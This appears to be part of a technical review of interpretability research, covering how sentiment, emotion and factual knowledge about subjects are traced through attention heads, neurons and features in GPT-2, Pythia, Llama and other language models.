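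Chen, Jin and colleagues distinguish this from self-repair, where a backup becomes active only after damage. They think the alternatives are all present while the model runs normally. However, removing either of the first two sets reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other set was still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are very important, or a set that works alone can fail when the rest of the model is active.

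A small set of connections can be largely sufficient for a task even if none of them is individually necessary. With only three connections, running from the input through the first MLP layer and one late head to the output, the model chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Removing them only one at a time would have made all three look unnecessary. If they worked only as a single chain, removing one should have disabled it, so they probably also take part in other routes.

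How much the explanations vary depends partly on what they have to reproduce. With another search method, the two least similar sets shared 6.4% of their connections when the search rewarded only the right name, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for all words. Matching a concept score on every prompt may likewise leave fewer alternatives than matching only its sign. Repeating the search with a penalty on the components already found would show how many alternatives remain.

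## What was found when sentiment was traced?

Tigges and colleagues published the best-documented trace of sentiment in 2023. They first found the attention heads involved by measuring effects on the model's output words, then tested whether those heads worked through the sentiment direction. Several later studies of emotion start from a direction instead.

### Nine heads in GPT-2 small

The prompts were template reviews of the form "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb]ed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The measure was the average score of five positive next words, such as "great", minus the average score of five negative ones. Heads are numbered from zero by layer and then position, so 7.1 is the second head of the eighth layer.

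In the first round of path patching, four heads (8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4) had a direct effect of at least 5% on this measure. From the last token, heads 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4 attend mainly to the adjective and the verb. Head 8.5 attends mainly to the second "movie", which head 9.2 also attends to.

The second round looked for whatever had put sentiment on "movie". Taking 8.5 and 9.2 as receivers, Tigges and colleagues found heads 7.1 and 7.5, which attend from "movie" to the adjective and the verb. Patching the routes from these two heads shifted the output measure by 7% and 4%. Their output at other positions made no such difference. Lower thresholds added three weaker heads:

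| What the heads do | Main heads | Weaker heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to "movie" | 7.1, 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Read "movie" from the last token | 8.5, 9.2 | 9.10 |
| Read the adjective and verb from the last token | 9.2, 10.1, 10.4 | 11.9 |

Patching the whole circuit at the adjective and verb tested its link to the sentiment direction. Patching along the sentiment direction alone flipped the model's verdict on 58.3% of reviews and moved the output measure by 54.8%. Patching along all directions flipped the verdict on 97% of reviews and moved the output measure by 75%.

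The direction looks less important by flip rate than by size of shift. A verdict flips roughly when the measure has moved halfway to the opposite review's value, and 54.8% is only just past halfway. By size of shift, the direction carries about 73% of the circuit's effect. Other directions must carry the rest, and a trace of the sentiment score would miss it. The test also doesn't show that a trace starting from the direction would pick out the same nine heads.

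### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues then studied a harder task in Pythia-2.8b. In one prompt, Carl hates parties and avoids them, Jack loves parties and joins them, and both are invited to a gala. The prompt ends with "Jack feels very", and the model has to give "excited" a higher probability than "nervous".

Here the sentiment moves in several steps. Some heads attend to the comma after "Jack loves parties" and write to the later "Jack" and to "feels". At the end of the prompt, heads then read from those two words. Three of the five most important heads both write to these words and read from them, which is possible because the heads are in different layers, so later ones can read what earlier ones wrote.

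To measure how much the commas matter, the researchers froze the attention weights and patched the vectors that heads copy from each position. Without the freeze, the model could have stopped attending to the altered commas.

| Patched positions | Change in the output measure |
|---|---|
| The phrase before each comma | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |
| Both | −75% |

The commas therefore matter about as much as the words that express the preference. The first two effects also add up to the third, which suggests that the two sources contribute separately.

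Distance increases the share that comes from punctuation. In another version of the stories, each preference ended in a full stop, and the researchers added irrelevant sentences after it, for example about a red hat. They divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases:

| Irrelevant tokens added | Full stops relative to phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
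| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

A rise in this ratio could mean either that the full stops matter more or that the phrases matter less. In both cases, splitting a head's contribution by source position will probably trace it to punctuation more often in longer texts.

A much larger model may also store emotion at particular tokens and retrieve it later. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, fitted directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To compute each direction, they averaged the model's activations over stories about that emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions along which neutral text varies. Scores along these directions follow whichever emotion is relevant at the current token. They don't persistently track how any one character feels, but the model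 can recover that by attending to earlier tokens.

### Where the 76% and 36% come from

Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Deleting the sentiment direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, which is the 76% in the paper's abstract. Deleting the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which is the abstract's 36%.

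Commas therefore account for 18 of the 38 points of accuracy lost, or 47% ("nearly half" in the abstract). Their share is smaller on the output measure, which fell by 71% when the direction was missing everywhere and by 18%, about a quarter as much, when it was missing at commas. Accuracy depends on how many verdicts change, so a modest shift in the output can have a large effect on it if many reviews are close calls.

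As a control, deleting random directions at every token changed both measures by less than 1%. Replacing the entire vector at each comma with the average comma vector reduced accuracy by 19 points, almost the same as deleting only the sentiment direction. For this task, most of the useful information at the commas therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

### Neurons that write along the direction

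The circuit contains only attention heads because Tigges and colleagues looked almost exclusively at heads. In a smaller analysis of GPT-2 small, they compared each neuron's output vector with the sentiment direction. A few neurons had a far higher cosine similarity with it than the rest, and several of these respond to words whose sentiment depends on context:

| Neuron | Active on |
|---|---|
| 1605 in layer 3 | "hesitate" after a negation |
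| 671 in layer 5 | Negative words after contractions such as "didn't" |
| 828 in layer 6 | "however" or "on the other hand" after something negative |
| 1237 in layer 6 | "but" after "not bad" |

These are easier to connect with sentiment than the top feature in Palit and colleagues' sentiment graphs, which was about equally active on positive and negative reviews.

The researchers traced the "not hesitate" neuron back one step further. They compared its input on "I would not hesitate" and "I would always hesitate", and used direct attribution to measure how much each component contributed to the difference. Most of it came from attention heads 1.0, 3.10 and 3.11 and the layer 2 MLP.

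Only a few neurons in that MLP layer contributed much. One of them, neuron 1154, responds to words such as "not", "no" and "don't". In "not hesitate" it is active on "not" but inactive on "hesitate", while in "always hesitate" it is active on "hesitate". Head 1.0 attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but doesn't if it is "always".

A plausible explanation is that head 1.0 brings the negation to "hesitate", which changes what the layer 2 neurons write there and so activates the "not hesitate" neuron. Direct attribution alone can't confirm this, and Tigges and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. The examples do offer a possible mechanism for an earlier finding, that the sentiment score of a negated word usually changes sign between the early and late layers.

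### Tracing six emotions

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* applies the same idea to anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust, and examines neurons as closely as heads. Wang and colleagues wrote 480 descriptions of everyday events, using no emotion words. They told Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to reply to each event in each of the six emotions, then fitted a direction for each emotion at each layer, using the last token of the prompt.

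Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by direct attribution to the emotion direction. They note that earlier work had picked out "emotion neurons" from their activations alone, and that switching those neurons off had inconsistent or trivial effects. A neuron can be very active on angry text without writing anything along the anger direction.

On new events, switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply lowered the emotion score summed over layers. Switching off up to 128 per layer lowered it only a little more. Attention heads showed the same pattern, and switching off random neurons or heads had almost no effect. Part of the initial drop is guaranteed by arithmetic, but the small difference between switching off 4 and 128 neurons indicates that the contributions are concentrated in a few units.

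Wang and colleagues then combined the top components into one circuit per emotion. They removed the instruction and added the average change that the emotion had produced in each component to that component. The replies expressed the intended emotion 99.65% of the time, compared with 91.22% when the researchers instead added the emotion directions to the residual stream. The difference was largest for surprise, at 100% compared with 67.71%.

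This shows that the components are sufficient to produce the emotion, but not that they compute it, because the added values come from runs that included the instruction. The instruction also names the emotion, as in "Always reply in anger", so the heads may be copying the requested tone. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the heads had to pick up sentiment from a review.

The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of 0.056) but many heads (0.454). Wang and colleagues conclude that neurons are specific to an emotion while attention pathways are shared. Chance could explain much of this contrast. Each circuit has 560 components, an average of ten per attention or MLP layer. The model has 24 heads or 8,192 neurons per layer, so two random sets of ten would share about 42% of their heads but only about 0.1% of their neurons. Compared with chance, the neurons overlap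 far more than the heads do.

The directions were also less effective in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Adding them produced the intended emotion more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% of the time for the four negative emotions. Ordinary instructions worked 84–96% of the time for all six emotions. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions induced by changing its activations.

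### From an image to the words of the prompt

Zhang and colleagues found something similar to the role of "movie" when they traced emotion through Qwen3-VL-4B, which describes images. They gave the model an emotional image and a paragraph about a neutral event. They then patched activations from these runs into runs with a neutral version of the image and checked how often the description expressed the right emotion.

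Patching the image's tokens helped most in layers 0 to 7, patching the prompt's neutral words helped most in layers 8 to 18, and patching the last token helped most from layer 19 onwards. The neutral words therefore seem to receive information about the image's emotion before the model starts its description.

The heads identified depended on the target layer. Those that affected the emotion direction at layer 19 differed between emotions, although sadness, anger and fear shared some. At the last layer, 35, the heads were largely the same for all four emotions. Tracing from the output missed some of the heads found by tracing from layer 19.

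They also traced the important heads back to neurons. For anger, the neurons behind the middle-layer heads corresponded to situations (words such as "killing"), while those behind the later heads corresponded to the emotion itself (words such as "angry").

The test of whether these heads improve the model's answers is less convincing. Strengthening attention to the image in the top ten heads for each emotion raised the score on one emotion benchmark from 53.92 to 59.12. Doing the same with random heads raised it to 56.35, almost half the gain. On a benchmark with finer emotion categories, random heads gave about a fifth of the gain. Some of the improvement probably comes from the model attending more to the image in general.

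### Do the middle layers matter?

The heads that Tigges and colleagues found are mostly in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 small. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) also points to the middle layers. The study used activation patching while models inferred the emotion in a described situation, and found that attention in these layers shaped the answer and focused on emotionally important words.

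Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, reached a different conclusion. Hatua trained a linear sentiment probe on GPT-2's final layer and measured how patching each layer changed the probe's prediction. When a positive word was swapped for a negative one, patching layers 0 to 3 had the strongest effects. Across 8,000 sentence pairs involving negation, sarcasm and other kinds of context, the effects peaked in either the first few layers or the last few, and never in layers 4 to 7.

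The reported counts conflict. Reportedly, seven of the 15 kinds of context peak in layers 0 to 2, yet layers 9, 10 and 11 are the three most important for 13 of the 15. The pattern may also come partly from the method. If each patch replaces the whole residual stream, patching the changed word at layer 0 is almost the same as changing the word itself, and patching the last layer where the probe reads replaces nearly everything the probe receives. Both effects would be large no matter where the model combined the words, so heads 7.1 and 7.5 could still be moving sentiment to "movie" in the layers between.

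## What was found when facts about a subject were traced?

A word like "great" expresses sentiment on its own, but neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone indicates basketball. To complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", a model has to combine the two names, recall the sport, and move that information to the last word, "of".

Most traces of such prompts support the same rough account, in which early attention heads copy "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", MLP layers at that position write facts about the athlete, and later heads copy the sport from "Jordan" to "of". Nearly all of these traces started from the score of an output word rather than from a concept direction fitted with a probe.

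### A head that works as a probe

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia-2.8B using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They kept only athletes whose sport the model predicted with more than 50% confidence. They traced the difference between the model's output scores for the athlete's own sport and for another sport. To do this, they used path patching to replace each component's direct contribution at the last token with its contribution for an athlete who plays the other sport.

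Only a small share of the components mattered. The most important head, 16.20, mainly copies from the end of the athlete's name. It also writes the sport back to the end of the name, where the next five heads in the ranking get much of their signal.

If we hold this head's attention fixed, we can trace an output word's vector back to the name, just as with a concept direction. For the unembedding vector u of "basketball", the matching direction at "Jordan" is

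w = (W_O W_V)ᵀ u

apart from the attention weight and the normalisation scale, which change only its length. Doing the same for "baseball" and "football" gives a three-way probe that needs no labelled athletes, apart from an average to centre the stream. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with this probe, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

When the probe was applied to earlier layers, it identified about 90% of the athletes' sports by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. It also worked fairly well when the model saw only the athlete's name, so the model looks up the sport before it reads a question about it.

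When the researchers traced what head 16.20 reads, MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 contributed the most, although the sport was already readable before most of these layers. The researchers think these layers amplify a signal that earlier layers wrote. If so, tracing only the largest contributions would identify the layers that amplify the signal but miss the earlier ones that look up the sport.

### When a word can stand in for an attribute

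The vector u applies at the end of the model. Using it at "Jordan" requires first mapping it through a head's weights, so the quality of the resulting direction depends on which head is chosen.

The word also has to identify the attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, describe several cases that they tried to keep out of their dataset:

- **Synonyms.** "Football" and "soccer" can name the same sport, so one word's score misses part of the signal.
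- **Several correct answers.** "The Eiffel Tower is in" can continue with "Paris" or "France".
- **Uninformative first tokens.** If an answer's first token is a single character, its score says little about the whole answer.
- **Shortcuts.** The model may get "male" from the name "Michael" without recalling anything about the person.

Even a good answer word doesn't isolate one sport, because anything that makes the model more likely to name a sport raises the scores of "basketball", "golf" and "tennis" together. Subtracting the vector for "golf" from the one for "basketball" cancels most of this shared effect. If no single word expresses the attribute, a direction fitted to labelled examples is the better target.

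### Several weak contributions that add up

Chughtai and colleagues deliberately kept the shared part. Their target was the correct word's score relative to the average word, on 106 prompts covering ten relations, again mostly in Pythia-2.8B. They split each head's contribution by source position and sorted the heads into three groups:

- **Subject heads** get at least ten times as much of their contribution from the name as from the rest of the question.
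- **Relation heads** show the reverse, and raise many possible answers, such as a whole range of sports.
- **Mixed heads** fall in between.

At the last token, the MLP layers also raise many possible answers without favouring the right one. Head 22.15, a mixed head, shows how the sources combine on the Michael Jordan prompt:

| Word | Added from the name | Added from "plays the sport of" | Total |
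|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.40 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| games | 0.27 | 1.08 | 1.35 |
| sports | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.34 |

The question alone favours "games", and the name shifts the total towards "basketball". Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct word's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These percentages exclude several components that lower the score.

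They also removed each group's direct route to the output. For sports, the model's loss rose by 17% without the subject heads and by 483% without the MLP layers. The loss covers the whole vocabulary, so it falls whenever a component favours sports over other words, even if it doesn't distinguish between sports. The larger rise therefore doesn't show that the MLP layers at the last token identify the sport. The Google DeepMind team's target compared two sports, which largely cancels such contributions, so the two studies can rank the components of the same model differently without contradicting each other.

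Subject heads often copy facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some still copy "basketball" to the last token, so a high basketball score there is weak evidence that the model is about to output "basketball".

The split by source position can also mislead. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, head 26.6 produced the right sport while attending only to the words of the question, because earlier heads had already moved the sport from the name to those words. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the question to the name, the head produced the same set of sports for every athlete.

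### Finding a basketball feature

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a faster way to find the attribute on the same task. The researchers took the layer 9 residual stream at "Jordan" in an 18-layer model and scored each SAE feature by a (d · ∇L), its activation times its gradient. The target L again compared two output words: it was the score of "basketball" minus that of "golf". The feature that clearly ranked first responds to basketball terms such as "layup" and "point guard". The same procedure found a baseball feature for Babe Ruth and a tennis feature for Serena Williams.

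An SAE feature activates when a linear function of the residual stream passes a threshold, so the feature gave the researchers a basketball probe from a single prompt. They then passed the feature's direction through the later heads' weights. The five heads that most raised "basketball" over "golf" were in layers 11, 13 and 14, and they also mapped the baseball and tennis features to words for those sports.

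Another feature, which responds to the ends of names such as "Judas Priest", had a high attribution for Jordan and Ruth but not for Williams. When the researchers changed a handful of athletes' surnames to Smith, the model kept its original answer in exactly the cases where this feature had a low attribution. For Serena Williams, the first name alone may be enough to produce the answer. Anthropic presents all of these results as preliminary.

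### Why the trace stalled in the early MLP layers

In Pythia-2.8B, the lookup happens mainly in MLP layers 2 to 6. The Google DeepMind team could remove the attention layers from layer 2 onwards with little loss of accuracy. For athletes with two-token names, they could also replace the input to these MLP layers with a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. This left a stack of five MLP layers that turns a name into a sport.

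A single neuron can't do this for many athletes at once. Before its activation function, a neuron's input is linear, so with summed name vectors

input(Michael Jordan) + input(Tim Duncan) = input(Michael Duncan) + input(Tim Jordan)

If the neuron is active on both real players, the left side is positive, so the neuron must also be active on at least one of the invented names.

In a third post on the project, Google DeepMind researchers tested whether many neurons each recognise a few full names, with their outputs adding up to the known facts. To measure how far a neuron responds to the combination of names, they used

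f(Michael Jordan) − f(Michael Smith) − f(Keith Jordan) + f(Keith Smith)

This quantity is zero if the neuron only adds up evidence from the two names, and positive if it responds specifically to the pair. In the typical neuron with a direct effect on the sport, the neuron's own activation function produced only about 23% of this quantity, and earlier layers had computed the rest.

Other results counted against the simple account. Cutting the connections between the MLP layers damaged performance. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly unrelated to those that mattered for another.

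The researchers then considered whether the model works in two stages, with the first layers giving each full name a distinctive code and later layers mapping the codes to sports. If the stages were cleanly separated, probes could not read the sport until the second stage, but trained probes improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The stages might be less sharply separated, but the researchers found that very hard to test.

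One neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, was recognisably linked to baseball. Its activation was higher for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89% of the time, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. However, the neuron also responded to unrelated text, including the "External" in "External Links".

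The researchers think they mostly failed to explain the lookup. This may be due to the task as much as the method. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport is little help in working out George Brett's, so there may be few meaningful intermediate steps to find.

### What transcoders and constructed models have added

Transcoders can continue a trace through MLP layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built an attribution graph for the Michael Jordan prompt. They started from the output word "basketball", which their 18-layer model gave a probability of 65%. One of the graph's two main paths runs from "plays" and "sport" through features that promote sports in general, and the other runs from the name through basketball features, which raise "basketball" and lower "football".

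Suppressing the features at the start of either path strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other path. This is evidence for the additive account from a different method and model.

At the name, the graph contains a layer 1 feature for the pair "Michael Jordan", as well as features for "Michael", features for other celebrities, and features with several unrelated meanings. One of the features with several meanings responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The trace goes further than the neuron analysis did, but it doesn't give a simple rule for the lookup, and a less famous athlete may not have a dedicated feature.

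Some of the benefit may not depend on transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are effectively ordinary neurons. On 30 prompts, it compared how much of each graph's signal passed through features instead of error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders did better on this measure than keeping only the most active neurons, but another did not.

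Other researchers build the lookup themselves instead of extracting it from a trained model. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, construct MLPs that store chosen facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer can instead store the answers to all the questions in the subject's vector and use a small MLP or a set of attention heads to select the one requested. In such a model, tracing the selecting MLP would not reveal where the facts are stored. These constructions show that a transformer can store facts in these ways, but not whether Pythia learned to do so.

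### Countries, relations and dates

The pattern found for sports is less consistent for other facts. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several correct answers. Attention in the middle layers clearly promoted the answers when the model listed cities in a country, but this effect was much less clear in two other datasets.

Heads can also write the category instead of candidate answers. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), several heads wrote "country" when the prompt asked where a university in Madrid is located. Using a set of word vectors as the target can also find specialised heads, such as the separate heads for nationalities and months that *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes in Mistral-7B.

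Unlike the other studies, Popovič and Färber started from a trained probe, but it recognises the relation between two things, not an attribute of one. The probe chose among 16 relations in Llama-3.1-8B. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" but 40% for "part of". Precision was lower for relations with many possible answers, which may be because the model represents them less distinctly, but the evidence for this is only correlational.

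The most detailed recent trace concerns dates. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) built transcoder graphs for questions whose answers change over time, such as who held a title in 2020, with output words as the targets. In Gemma-2-2B, 31 features at the year tokens, all in layers 4 to 7, appeared in every graph. For each year, about 40 more were common to that year's graphs.

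Some features linked a date to events from that time. One in layer 7 responded to language about the coronavirus pandemic. Others, in layer 14, were active on people, places and events from particular periods, but not on subjects without a date. These came closest to representing a date as an attribute of a subject, since most of the other features responded to a year stated in the prompt.

To test the 31 shared features, the researchers reversed and amplified their activations. For 2020, this lowered the answers' F1 score from 0.91 to 0.38. Doing the same to 31 random features lowered it only to 0.74. Questions that didn't name a year scored 0.45 to 0.51, so the intervention lowered the score more than leaving out the year did. Imposing a year worked less well. Amplifying the features for 2020 raised the score from 0.07 to 0.18, while stating the year in the question gave 0.35.

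Govindan and colleagues also report that an earlier method based on integrated gradients had missed the layer 14 features and pointed to attention heads in layers 0, 2 and 7. This may be partly because the earlier method ranked whole heads and MLP layers, and a layer's total can easily hide the effect of a few date features.
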